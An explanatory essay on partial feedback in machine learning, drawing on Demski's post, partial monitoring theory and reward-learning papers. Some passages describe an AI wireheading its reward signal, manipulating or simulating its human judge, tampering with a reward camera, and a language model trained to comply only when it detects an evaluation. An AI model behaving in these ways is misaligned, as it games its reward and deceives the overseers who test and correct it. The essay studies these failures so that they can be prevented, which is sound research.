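# Partial feedback and the hypotheses it cannot rule out

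## What is partial feedback, and what does it fail to rule out?

In machine learning, a computer program learns a rule from examples and corrections, instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. To build a spam filter, for example, a programmer labels many thousands of emails as spam or not, then runs a training procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match her labels. Other systems learn from other kinds of correction, such as a score that rises when a game goes well, or a person's choice of the better of two answers. Labels, scores and choices like these are all called feedback, and whoever supplies the feedback is the trainer.

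We can think of a learner as choosing among hypotheses. A hypothesis is a rule, or function, that gives an output for every input the learner could ever meet, including inputs that never come up in training. For example, someone might see the numbers 1, 2, 4 and have to name the next one. The rule could be "double each time", which gives 8, or "add one, then two, then three", which gives 7. Both rules fit the numbers seen so far but disagree about the next one.

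A learner receives correction through a feedback channel, such as a reward number, a human rating, or a label of true or false. The surviving hypotheses are all those consistent with the feedback so far, a set that learning theory calls the version space. Some may be undesired, meaning that they fit the feedback but would lead the learner to act against the trainer's intention in some situation. Training a neural network adjusts a large collection of numbers to produce a single rule, rather than eliminating rules from a stored list. If training has gone well, that rule is one of the surviving hypotheses. Which one it is depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it end up with one surviving hypothesis rather than another.

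Most useful rules compute intermediate quantities between input and output. A spam filter, for example, might compute something like an estimate of whether the sender is a real business before it classifies an email. The programmer marks only the classification right or wrong, not the estimate. An internal quantity like this, which a learner uses to explain its data and which receives no feedback of its own, is called a latent. Forbidding latents would remove much of what makes learning work. For instance, a weather model that infers an unmeasured front will usually forecast rain better than one that can only repeat yesterday's rain gauge reading.

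### A cleaning robot and three rules

Suppose a robot cleans an office floor. After each round, a ceiling camera photographs the floor, and software scores the round 1 if the picture shows no dirt and 0 if it shows any. This score is the robot's only feedback. It also appears on a screen in the caretaker's office, and the caretaker likes to see a 1. The robot has five possible actions: vacuum, mop, scrub, drag an object across the floor, or write a line of text to the caretaker's screen in place of the score. During training, the floor has no loose objects to drag and the robot isn't yet connected to the screen, so the last two actions do nothing.

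Here are three rules the robot might have learned and what each would lead it to do. When more than one action would serve a rule's aim, we assume the robot takes the quickest.

| Situation | Remove the dirt | Make the camera report no dirt | Please the person who reads the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: crumbs on bare floor | Vacuums; score 1 | Vacuums; score 1 | Vacuums; score 1 |
| Training: fresh coffee on bare floor | Mops; score 1 | Mops; score 1 | Mops; score 1 |
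| Training: dried mud on bare floor | Scrubs; score 1 | Scrubs; score 1 | Scrubs; score 1 |
| Later: wine stain, loose rug nearby, screen connected | Scrubs; the stain is gone | Drags the rug over the stain | Writes "floor clean" on the screen |

With five actions available in each of four situations, there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 possible rules. If each of the three training messes has only one action that clears it, three rounds of feedback cut the 625 rules to five, which differ only in what the robot does about the wine. Three of the five are in the table. The other two would have the robot vacuum or mop the stain, which would be ineffective but not deceptive.

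Now suppose the trainer thinks of the wine stain in time and adds it to the training. Writing on the screen leaves the stain visible to the camera, so it scores 0 and that rule is eliminated, along with vacuuming and mopping. Scrubbing scores 1. Dragging the rug over the stain also scores 1, because the picture shows a rug and no dirt. These last two rules would both remain even after a million more rounds with wine and rugs, since both actions score 1 every time. If the trainer added a bonus for speed, dragging the rug would score higher than scrubbing.

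The hypotheses that feedback fails to rule out depend on the channel it comes through. Suppose the caretaker types in the number himself after reading the screen. Writing "floor clean" now also earns a 1, as long as he believes it, so three rules fit the feedback from the wine stain, where two did before. Adding a human to the loop has created more ways to go wrong, at least in this toy case, where the caretaker never leaves his office to look at the floor.

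### Three ways of being partial

Partial feedback covers only some of what the learner computes or does and leaves the learner to infer the rest. The robot's score is partial in three respects, which need different fixes.

Partial feedback covers only some inputs. Nobody scored the robot on wine and rugs, so its behavior there depended on whatever rule it had learned. The obvious fix is to test the robot in more situations, which in the example ruled out three of the five remaining hypotheses.

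Partial feedback covers outputs but not the latents behind them. Inside the robot, one quantity might track how much dirt is on the floor, and another how much dirt will appear in the camera's picture. On a bare floor, the two rise and fall together. The trainer scores only the robot's actions, so a robot guided by the picture receives exactly the same corrections as one guided by the floor. If two such robots acted alike on every possible input, they would hold the same hypothesis by the definition above, and the difference would matter only to someone who inspected their internals. In practice, latents matter because they determine how a rule learned in the scored rounds extends to the unscored ones. The two quantities differ when there is a rug. More scored rounds on bare floors would not help, and the trainer would need some way to inspect or correct the quantity itself.

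The score also depends on what a sensor detects, which can differ from what is true. The trainer cares about dirt, but the camera records only visible surfaces and misses any dirt under a rug. Training on every possible input doesn't fix this, as the million rounds with wine and rugs showed. A human judge in place of the camera would also miss things, though different ones. To fix the problem, the trainer has to change how the room is checked, for instance by sending someone to lift the rug, and then has to ask what that person could fail to notice.

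A channel can have one of these problems without the others. A camera that detected all dirt, even under rugs, would still not show how the robot behaves in rooms nobody had tested. A trainer could also test every room and still have only the camera's picture to judge by.

### Demski's claim

Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as their builders intend), made a general claim from cases like these in "Complete Feedback", a short post dated 1 November on the discussion forum LessWrong (2024). The post is near the end of *Pointing at Normativity*, a series by Demski that opens with a research agenda on how a machine might learn norms.

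The post is about corrigibility, roughly the property of an AI system that lets its trainers keep correcting it. Demski contrasts two kinds of interface. With complete feedback, the trainer can correct anything in the system, including its hypotheses. With partial feedback, the trainer only ever corrects some of the system's propositions, and the rest serve as latent variables that help predict the corrected ones.

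He claims that a system with partial feedback always retains some undesired hypotheses that no feedback through its channel can eliminate. He presents complete feedback as necessary for safety, "in some sense", but says it is not sufficient, because so much would still depend on the trainer giving the right corrections.

The post names several hypotheses of this kind. Two belong to reinforcement learning, in which a learner is trained with numerical rewards for what it does. The wireheading hypothesis is that only the reward signal itself counts, so seizing the signal would be best. The office robot would be following this hypothesis if it found the cable that carries the score and sent a constant 1 through it. The human-manipulation hypothesis is that whatever the human will approve is good, however the approval came about. The rule that writes "floor clean" on the caretaker's screen is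 a small example.

A third case in the post, which Demski takes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is the human simulator. This is a system that answers questions with what the human judge would believe instead of what its own information supports. If the stain were under the rug and someone asked such a robot whether the floor was clean, it would answer yes, because the caretaker would think so.

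Demski added the remaining case in the comments below the post. A reader had suggested that a system could count as "purely epistemic", or concerned with knowledge alone, if its training depended only on whether statements were true or false and never on whether outcomes were good or bad. Demski replied that such training cannot rule out agentic hypotheses, which are rules that use predictions to act on the world. For example, a program might forecast which rooms will be dirty tomorrow in a building where the manager sends cleaners according to the forecast, so the forecast affects which rooms end up dirty. A rule that picks its forecasts partly for their effects could match an honest forecaster on every forecast that anybody has checked, so on Demski's account, feedback about truth alone would not rule it out.

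"Always" is a strong claim, and Demski argues for it without giving a formal definition of feedback or a proof. When a commenter asked to see the mathematics, Demski agreed that it was missing. He explained that the post had started as a quick private message and said he thought the idea deserved a better write-up.

His replies also add a condition that the bare claim leaves out, which is that the space of hypotheses has to be rich enough to contain the undesired ones. A robot that could only vacuum, mop and scrub would have 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible rules, and the four situations in the table would rule out all but the right one. This would be true even though the feedback is just as partial, with the camera still seeing only surfaces and no latent receiving any correction. So "always" is too strong, and the claim is better read as one about learners flexible enough to represent the gap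 between what the trainer wants and what the channel registers. It is easy to prove that no feedback can separate two hypotheses that give every possible piece of feedback the same probability. It is harder to establish that, for a given learner and channel, some undesired hypothesis matches the intended one in this way.

The claim is also about which hypotheses fit the feedback, not which one the learner adopts. Even if a rug-dragging rule fits all the scores, a robot trained on them may not drag rugs. If it doesn't, the reason is something other than the scores.

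### How this differs from bad feedback and from scarce data

Partial feedback is a different problem from wrong feedback. If a smudge on the lens gives a clean floor a 0, the robot learns something foolish, and the fix is to wipe the lens or average over enough rounds that occasional errors cancel out. Neither fix helps with the three training rows of the table, because the floor really was clean each time the camera reported it clean. An auditor could confirm that every score was correct and still not rule out the rug rule.

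The two problems overlap in one case. When a round with the rug is scored through the camera, it earns a 1 that is a mistake by the trainer's standards. Feedback based on appearances will start to include wrong scores once the learner acts where appearance and fact differ. But the feedback had already failed to rule out the rule that exploits this difference when every score was still correct.

The other familiar explanation for a learner that picks the wrong rule is too little data. After 1, 2, 4, one more number decides between doubling and adding, so the usual response to a doubtful rule is to collect more examples. Too little data was part of the robot's problem. The rule of writing on the screen fit the first three situations, but the fourth ruled it out because its action there earned a different score. The rug rule was not ruled out, because it earned the same score as scrubbing. Demski's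 hypotheses that feedback cannot rule out are those that remain no matter how much feedback the same channel provides.

Gaps in coverage are harder to classify. If the trainer could have staged the missing situation but didn't, the gap is only a shortage of data. But some situations can't be staged, even in principle. The rule "scrub until the caretaker retires, and after that use the rug" agrees with the intended rule in every round before the retirement, however many rounds there are and however good the camera is. No trainer can collect scores from after the retirement until it happens.

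## When can no amount of feedback eliminate a hypothesis?

Feedback counts against a hypothesis only if some rival made that feedback more probable. Suppose the office robot's software weighs two accounts of what the trainer wants, "remove the dirt" and "make the camera report no dirt". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives the update:

odds after the feedback = odds before × (probability of the feedback if the first account is right ÷ probability of the feedback if the second is right)

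The score comes through the camera under both hypotheses, so the same action in the same room earns the same score whichever is right. The fraction in brackets is therefore always 1, and a robot that starts out favoring dirt removal by 3 to 1 will still favor it by 3 to 1 after a million rounds. Hypotheses that give every possible piece of feedback the same probability are observationally equivalent, and only the prior, the odds the learner began with, separates them.

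By contrast, more data will keep lowering the odds of any rival whose predictions differ from those of the intended hypothesis by a fixed amount, however small. If the intended hypothesis gives each observation a probability of 1 and the rival gives it 0.99, each observation multiplies the rival's odds by 0.99. One observation barely matters, but after 500 the odds have fallen by a factor of about 150 (0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066), and after 1,000 by a factor of about 23,000. If the rival gives each observation a probability of 0.9999 instead, its odds take roughly 50,000 observations to fall by a factor of 150.

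Some rivals differ from the intended hypothesis but still survive, because the difference shrinks as feedback comes in. If a rival gives the first observation a probability of 1/2, the second 3/4, the third 7/8 and so on, the product of these probabilities never drops below about 0.29. Feedback can therefore never reduce the rival's odds against the intended hypothesis by more than a factor of 3.5. So exact equivalence is sufficient but not necessary for a hypothesis to survive.

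Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. A trainer may be able to identify part of a rule but not all of it. The robot vacuums up crumbs from a bare floor under every surviving rule, so the trainer can identify the right response to crumbs from the scores, but not the right response to wine beside a loose rug.

### A twin for every intended rule

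No amount of feedback can distinguish the intended rule from one that differs from it only on inputs where feedback never arrives. Let f be the intended rule, and suppose that feedback can never arrive on some input x, which has at least two possible outputs. Let g be a rule that gives a different output from f on x and the same output on every other input. Because f and g differ only on x, they give every possible piece of feedback the same probability. If the learner's class of hypotheses contains g, no feedback can eliminate g without also eliminating f.

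The argument depends on the assumption that the class contains g. This holds whenever the class is closed under patching, meaning that we can change any rule's outputs outside R however we like and still have a rule in the class. The robot's 625 rules are closed under patching. With the wine stain unscored, we could replace the intended rule's action there with any of the four others, so the intended rule had four twins. With ten unscored situations, it would have 5^10 − 1 = 9,765,624.

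If a learner may choose only among straight lines, y = ax + b, exact feedback at two points determines the line everywhere, including places where no feedback will ever arrive. Changing a line's value at one point produces something that isn't a line, so the class excludes the altered rules that feedback could not rule out. This helps only if the trainer has chosen the right class. If the intended rule is a curve, the learner will settle on a wrong line after two points, with no other line in the class that fits the feedback.

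Demski asks for a "sufficiently rich" space of hypotheses, and closure under patching is one way to make that phrase precise. The twin result is weaker than his claim in one respect, because g need not do harm on x. But if the class contains every possible patch, it contains the one with the worst available output. The argument also covers channels that reach every input but fail to distinguish some outputs. The office robot's rug rule is a twin of this kind.

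Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies this reasoning to safety tests of language models. Here R is the set of conversations that a finite test can produce, and a hypothesis about the model is verifiable only if no other hypothesis gives the same distribution of test results. The theorem assumes that the model's behavior can depend on some signal correlated with being tested, and that the class of possible policies includes one that complies when the signal is present and does something else when it is absent. To show that ordinary training can produce such a policy, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, so that it complied when a prompt explicitly marked an evaluation and diverged when the prompt conveyed the same intent implicitly. The experiment shows that the assumptions can hold for a real network, but it does not measure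 how often training would produce such a policy by accident.

### When a learner can pay to find out

In the twin argument, what the feedback covers is fixed, but a learner can often choose which feedback to collect, and collecting some of it incurs more loss. Partial monitoring is the branch of learning theory that studies this choice. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) describes it as a repeated game. In each round, the learner picks an action and the environment picks an outcome, both from finite lists. A loss matrix, with a row for each action and a column for each outcome, gives the loss for each pair, and a feedback matrix of the same shape gives the symbol the learner observes. The learner knows both matrices from the start, but during play it observes only the symbol, never the loss. After T rounds, its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best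 single action in hindsight.

*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) describes a two-action game that no learner can play well. A filter marks each email "spam" or "not spam" and loses 1 for each mistake. It always observes the same symbol, whichever label it chose and whether or not the email was spam.

With this feedback, no filter can do well on both a stream of T emails that are all spam and a stream of T emails with no spam. The filter observes the same symbols on both streams, so it marks the same expected number of emails, s, as spam. Its expected loss is T − s on the first stream and s on the second. These add up to T, so its expected loss is at least T/2 on one of the streams, while the best single action for that stream loses nothing.

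A general test for larger games uses a signal matrix for each action. The matrix has a row for each symbol the action can produce and a column for each outcome, with a 1 where the outcome produces the symbol and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying this matrix by the outcome frequencies gives the symbol frequencies, which the learner can estimate from the symbols it observes. A game is globally observable if, for every pair of actions, the row of differences between their losses is a weighted sum of rows from the signal matrices. The learner can then apply the same weights to the symbol frequencies to estimate which action is better.

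In the spam game, the losses of the two actions differ by (−1, 1), where the first entry is for spam and the second is for other email. Each signal matrix is the single row (1, 1), and no multiple of (1, 1) equals (−1, 1), so the game fails the test.

We can add a third action, "don't know", which has a loss of c and reveals what the email was. Its signal matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Subtracting the first row from the second gives (−1, 1), so the game becomes globally observable for any c.

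How fast regret grows depends on a stricter condition, called local observability. The possible outcome frequencies can be divided into regions according to which action is best. Two actions are neighbors if their regions share a border that is one dimension lower than the regions themselves. The game is locally observable if, for any two neighbors, the learner can estimate how much better one is than the other using only signals from actions that are also best along the whole border. When two neighbors are nearly tied, the learner can then find out which is better without playing an action much worse than either.

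If a share p of the email is spam, marking everything "spam" loses 1 − p per email on average, marking everything "not spam" loses p, and "don't know" loses c. The two guesses tie at p = 1/2, where each loses 1/2. The cost of asking therefore determines the class of the game:

| Cost of "don't know" | When it is a best action | Observability | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action not available | Never | Neither | T |
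| More than 1/2 | Never | Global only | T^(2/3) |
| Exactly 1/2 | Only when half the email is spam | Local | T^(1/2) |
| Between 0 and 1/2 | When the share of spam is between c and 1 − c | Local | T^(1/2) |
| 0 | Always | No neighbors to compare | 0 |

A rough calculation explains the exponents. Suppose that each look at the truth adds a fixed amount of regret and the learner looks k times. Its estimate is off by about 1/√k, which could add T/√k regret over T rounds. The total, k + T/√k, is smallest when k is around T^(2/3), which makes the total about T^(2/3) as well. When looking adds no regret, the only remaining regret comes from statistical noise. In T rounds a learner can't reliably tell apart two actions whose average losses differ by 1/√T, and choosing the wrong one adds T × 1/√T, or T^(1/2). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the regret is about 1,000 in the locally observable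 case, 10,000 in the globally observable case and 1,000,000 in the hopeless case.

Finite games can have only these four rates, up to logarithmic factors. Bartók and colleagues completed the proof for outcomes drawn at random and for most games against an adversary. Lattimore and Szepesvári later proved it for the remaining adversarial games, which contain an action that is never the only best one, such as "don't know" with a loss of exactly 1/2. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) obtains the T^(1/2) and T^(2/3) rates for games with infinitely many outcomes if losses and signals are linear in the outcome. Without such structure, other rates are possible. The same paper cites Lattimore's result that every exponent from 1/2 to 1 occurs in some game with infinitely many outcomes.

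In a hopeless game, some accounts of the environment predict the same feedback for every action but imply different best actions. A game can have very partial feedback without being hopeless. In one of Bartók and colleagues' examples, a seller names a price and learns only whether the buyer accepted it, not how much the buyer would have paid. The game is still globally observable, so the seller's regret grows as T^(2/3).

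For the office robot, sending someone to lift the rug would serve the same purpose as "don't know". It would make a hopeless problem solvable, though at some loss. The comparison is limited because a learner in partial monitoring has the loss matrix from the start, whereas a robot that has to infer what its trainer wants doesn't. A designer could treat each thing the trainer might want as a separate outcome, but would then have to list them all in advance.

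### When the signal is faint

Many channels carry a weak signal about the cases that matter, instead of a clear one or none. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a single-author working paper, gives a lower bound on what a learner loses in this situation. The learner asks for labels that say which of two actions is better. There are two possible worlds, which differ only on a fraction α of the cases, called the hard cases. On a hard case, the label favors a particular action with probability 1/2 + ε in one world and 1/2 − ε in the other. On all other cases the label is a coin flip, and the two worlds agree about the rewards. A third number, γ, is the average reward per case that the learner forgoes by acting on the wrong world. After n cases, whatever the learner's method, its expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

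(γ/4) × exp(−n × α × κ), where κ = 4ε × artanh(2ε)

Here artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, and κ measures how much evidence one label on a hard case gives about which world is real. Only a fraction α of cases give any such evidence, so n cases give at most nακ on average. A standard inequality converts this bound into a minimum probability of picking the wrong world, and each wrong pick incurs a loss of γ.

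Suppose that 1 case in 100 is hard and that the label leans 55 to 45, so α = 0.01 and ε = 0.05. Let γ be 0.01, the largest value it can have here, since rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the worlds differ on only 1% of cases. Then κ is about 0.020. The bound is 0.0025 before any feedback, 0.0020 after 1,000 cases, and 0.00034 after 10,000. Reducing it to a hundredth of its starting value takes about 23,000 cases, of which only about 230 are hard. If the lean shrinks from 5 percentage points to 2.5, the same reduction takes about 92,000 cases. The number of cases needed grows without limit as the lean approaches 0. If the lean is 0, κ is also 0, and the bound stays at 0.0025 no matter how much feedback there is.

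Gaikwad also shows that a flag marking the hard cases is enough to find the right world. The learner labels only flagged cases and takes a majority vote. With the numbers above, this reduces the expected loss to 0.001 within about 46,000 cases, using about 460 labels. The learner needs fewer labels but still has to wait for hard cases to arrive. The n in the lower bound has to count every case that arrives, because a learner that could skip the easy ones without counting them would collect evidence a hundred times faster. Obtaining the flag is the harder problem in practice, since a trainer who knew exactly where the channel was unreliable would already know much of what the feedback was supposed to teach.

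### Ambiguity that does no harm

Some surviving hypotheses don't matter, because acting on any of them leads to the same result. The clearest examples come from reward learning, in which a program infers a reward function from people's behavior or choices and then plans with it. Andrew Ng and co-authors proved in 1999 that a whole family of changes to a reward function leaves the best behavior as it was. The method, called potential shaping, assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each state of the world. With a discount factor d, which makes later rewards count for less, the new reward for a step is

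new reward = old reward + d × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Suppose a robot in a lobby can enter a dirty room directly, for a reward of 6, or go through a corridor, for 0 on the first step and 10 on the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route is worth 6 and the corridor route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Let the potential Φ be 2 in the lobby, 5 in the corridor and 0 in the room, where the task ends. The direct route then earns 6 − 2 = 4. The corridor route earns 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 and then 10 − 5 = 5, which is worth 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 7. Both routes lose 2, the potential of the lobby, so the corridor is still better by 3. In general, the potential of every state along the way cancels out, because the formula adds it on arrival and subtracts it on departure. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every route.

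*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a general criterion. For a given kind of data and a given use, ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same result in that use. The paper works out which changes to the reward function cannot be detected from each common kind of data, even when the data is unlimited.

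Demonstrations by an expert can fail to rule out many reward functions. Ng and Stuart Russell studied this problem in 2000, with a learner that assumes the expert behaves optimally and looks for a reward that would explain the behavior. A constant reward always fits, because any behavior is optimal when every action earns the same. A stronger assumption is that the expert takes every optimal action some of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that the demonstrated policy then determines exactly which actions are optimal in each state, so a constant reward fits only if the expert sometimes takes every available action in every state.

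Another common source of data is comparisons, in which a person sees two sequences of behavior and picks the better one. Surprisingly, noisy choices can reveal more than perfect ones. Suppose the person's chance of picking the better sequence follows the usual formula, which depends on the difference in value between the two. At a standard noise level, the person chooses correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 2, so the error rate shows how far apart the sequences are in value. If the person never errs, the choices show only which sequence is better. Order alone can't settle whether a sure second-best result is better than a coin flip between the best and the worst, so in an environment with chance in it, Skalse and colleagues find noiseless comparisons insufficient even for computing an optimal policy. Noise has this advantage only if it has exactly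 the assumed form. The results also assume that people judge the sequences themselves, which isn't true when a judge sees only part of what happened.

For most of the other sources, the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the learner will use the reward to find an optimal policy in the same environment, but it can become harmful if the environment changes. Suppose that mopping leaves the floor dry half the time and wet half the time, and that the true reward is 1 for dry and 0 for wet. A rival reward gives −9 for dry and 10 for wet. Both average 0.5 per mopping, so any data that depend only on expected reward will fit both. In a building with better ventilation, where the floor ends up dry 90% of the time, the true reward for mopping averages 0.9 and the rival averages −7.1. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment's dynamics differ from the old, for any expected value,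 some reward that fits the old data perfectly has that value. The rival is again a twin, which matches the intended reward in the training building but differs from it elsewhere. Comparisons of single steps would rule it out, because a person would say that dry is better than wet. But even those comparisons do not constrain the reward on steps that were impossible during training.

This criterion separates harmless ambiguity from harmful ambiguity but doesn't measure the harm. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure it by defining a loss for the intended use and finding the choice with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit the feedback. They call that worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use. For example, if the difference in value between two policies ranges from −0.2 to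 0.6 across those rewards, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0.2, and the uninformativeness is 0.4.

By this measure, feedback that is worthless for one purpose can be perfect for another. An expert's demonstrations may be consistent with a vast range of rewards, but a learner that only has to match the expert's performance in the same environment can copy the expert exactly and do as well as the expert under all of them. Many existing methods instead pick one of these rewards arbitrarily and plan as though it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli object that this gives no guarantee about the result and no warning when the choice is bad.

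### One correct answer among several

In one kind of partial feedback, common in training language models, a question has several acceptable answers and the learner sees only one of them. *Partial Feedback Online Learning* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual way of eliminating hypotheses fails in this setting. Suppose one hypothesis always answers 0 and another always answers 1, and the trainer reveals that 0 was acceptable. This doesn't rule out the second hypothesis, because 1 may also have been acceptable.

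Shao and colleagues solve this by tracking sets of hypotheses. They assume that the acceptable answers to every question are exactly those that some fixed, unknown set of hypotheses would give. In the example, seeing a 0 rules out the set containing only "always 1", but not the set containing only "always 0" or the set containing both. A learner that tracks sets this way can limit its mistakes for any finite class of hypotheses, although the first limit they derive grows exponentially with the size of the class. For ten hypotheses, it is 637 mistakes, however long the game lasts.

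Without the assumption about the fixed set, they prove that regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds even with only two hypotheses. For example, suppose every question has two acceptable answers. One is a fresh random number between 1 and 1,000, which the trainer reveals after the learner has answered. The other is "yes" every time or "no" every time, and the trainer never reveals it. The two hypotheses are "always yes" and "always no", so neither ever produces the revealed numbers, which breaks the assumption. The numbers carry no information about which word is acceptable, so the feedback is as useless as in the hopeless spam game, even though it is true and different every round. Apart from a rare lucky guess at the number, the learner will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases, while one of its two hypotheses never errs.

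*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of feedback on such tasks. The trainer can reveal every correct answer, reveal one correct answer, or say whether the learner's own answer was correct. A learner does not always learn more from seeing a correct answer than from a yes or no, as the paper shows with a three-label example. Under every hypothesis but one, label 1 is correct on every input, along with either 2 or 3, depending on the input. Under the remaining hypothesis, 2 and 3 are correct on every input and 1 never is.

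A learner that tries label 1 once and is told whether it was correct knows which kind of target it faces. If 1 was correct, it can answer 1 from then on, and if not, it can answer 2. But if the trainer instead reveals one correct label per example and never chooses 1, the learner sees only 2s and 3s, which fit both kinds of target. However many examples it sees, answering 1 could be wrong every time, and answering 2 or 3 on a new input could be a guess.

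If a trainer shows only answers that several hypotheses have in common, the learner can't tell these hypotheses apart, so it has to find answers that are correct under all of them. For a finite set of labels, with at most ℓ correct for each input, Hanneke and colleagues show that a class is learnable from single correct answers if and only if the overlaps of up to ℓ + 1 of its hypotheses are learnable from complete sets of correct answers. Even when learning from single answers is possible, it can require many more examples. With up to three correct labels per input, halving the permitted error rate can multiply the number of examples needed by about eight, compared with about two when the trainer reveals complete sets.

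Feedback in ordinary language can carry much more information than a label or a score. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives only comments and never observes its reward. The paper proves that the learner can still learn to act well, under several assumptions. The true hypothesis must be among those the learner considers, and the learner must be able to work out what reward each hypothesis implies and check whether a comment is consistent with it. On average, the true hypothesis must pass this check at least as well as any other.

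More informative feedback can make learning exponentially faster. In one of the paper's examples, the learner has to find a hidden chain of reasoning steps, with a fixed number of options for each step. The paper measures difficulty as, roughly, the largest number of actions in a row that can each have a significantly uncertain reward, even after feedback on all the earlier ones. For five steps with ten options each, and leaving out constants, this measure is at most 100,000 when the feedback indicates only whether the whole chain is right. It drops to 50 when the feedback identifies the first wrong step, and to 5 when it also corrects that step. If the feedback shows the whole correct chain, the measure is a constant that doesn't depend on the chain's length.

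These comments speed up learning because they carry information about the reward. If two hypotheses fit every possible comment equally well but disagree about the reward of some action, the measure is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies, however detailed the comments are. The example also has only one correct chain, so seeing it shows that every other chain is wrong. In Hanneke and colleagues' setting, where an input can have several correct answers, a demonstration shows that one answer is correct but not whether the others are.

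## Why can rewards not rule out seeking the reward itself?

A learner receives every reward through some channel. Under the wireheading hypothesis, only the signal at the end of that channel counts, so the hypothesis can fit any score, whether or not the learner earned it. If the ceiling camera misses some crumbs and the office robot receives a 1, the hypothesis still fits, because the signal was a 1.

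In the office example, "remove the dirt" and "make the camera report no dirt" explained the score equally well because both hypotheses included the camera. But a learner may hold a simpler version of the intended hypothesis, in which the score measures the dirt directly. That version becomes less likely each time the camera makes an error.

In a post about how a machine might learn norms, Demski wrote that feedback on outputs can't eliminate wireheading or human manipulation. A reader asked whether this was an actual result or just something Demski believed strongly. Demski replied that he had thought there might be a suitable citation but hadn't found one, and gave his reasoning instead. It concerned model-based reinforcement learning, in which the learner builds a model of how its actions lead to observations and rewards, then uses the model to plan. The model that best fits the data traces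 the reward to its physical source, such as a button that the trainer presses. The trainer would prefer a model that traces the reward to some kind of values, but that model may predict the rewards less accurately.

### What ten mistakes are worth

Suppose the robot has received 1,000 scores, of which 10 were mistakes. In those 10 rounds there were crumbs under a desk, where the robot's own sensors detected them but the camera couldn't. A wireheading hypothesis with an accurate model of the camera gives all 1,000 scores a probability of 1. The simple version of the intended hypothesis treats the mistakes as noise and allows a 1% chance that any given score is wrong. The probability it gives to the whole record is

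0.99^990 × 0.01^10 ≈ 4.8 × 10^−25

The intended hypothesis falls behind its rival by about 81 bits, where each bit is a factor of 2. The ten mistakes account for 66 of those bits and the 990 correct scores for the rest. For the two hypotheses to end up equally probable, the prior odds would have to favor the intended one by about 2 × 10^24 to 1. Many theoretical learners use a prior that halves for every extra bit it takes to describe a hypothesis. For such a learner, the intended hypothesis would have to be 81 bits, or about ten typed characters, shorter than its rival. Another 1,000 scores with the same share of mistakes would add another 81 bits, so enough such scores would outweigh any fixed advantage in the prior.

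The result depends on the mistakes having a pattern. If they came from random flickers in the cable, the wireheading hypothesis would also have to allow for 1% noise. The two hypotheses would then fit the data equally well, and only the prior would separate them. A human rater's mistakes often have a pattern, for example when the rater gives higher marks to confident wording.

The intended hypothesis can also recover the 81 bits by including the pattern. "The trainer wants the dirt gone, and the camera can't see under desks" predicts all 1,000 scores as well as the wireheading hypothesis does, so the two are observationally equivalent again. They can share a model of the office, the dirt and the camera, and differ only in which part of it is the goal. Wireheading therefore has a predictive advantage only over a version of the intended hypothesis that leaves out the pattern. The intended hypothesis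 can at best tie, because the wireheading hypothesis already predicts the signal perfectly.

### The box and the camera

A capable agent can cause the camera to make a mistake instead of waiting for one. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyzes an idealized agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. Cohen and Hutter explain the argument for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for The Conversation.

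Cohen et al. imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera sees. Past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so the agent could conclude that either one determines its reward. Cohen et al. call the first explanation the distal model and the second the proximal model, because the box is farther than the camera from the agent's own computation. The proximal model is a form of the wireheading hypothesis.

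The agent can test the two models by holding a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper. This rules out the distal model, which is the one the trainer intended. Cohen and colleagues write that "no observation can refute" the idea that sending the reward was itself what satisfied the trainer.

The trainer might try to rule out the proximal model in advance by holding up pieces of paper during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as wrong. When a host of the podcast Hear This Idea suggested something similar in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen answered that the proximal model could adapt to "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which fits the marked rewards too. This version is a little more complicated, and Cohen said he would like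 people to investigate whether enough such complications could stop an agent from considering the model at all.

The agent runs the paper test only if several assumptions hold. It must be at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. It must also plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes knowing when information is worth the reward given up to get it. For example, suppose an agent earns 0.7 per round by improving the world and gives the proximal model a 1% chance of being right. If that model is right, the agent would earn 1 per round by controlling what the camera sees. Running the test means giving up 10 units of reward. Over a million rounds, a 1% chance of gaining 0.3 per round is worth 3,000, so the agent should run the test. Over 50 rounds, the expected gain is only 0.15, so it should not. Cohen and colleagues therefore discuss agents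 that plan only a short way ahead as one possible safeguard.

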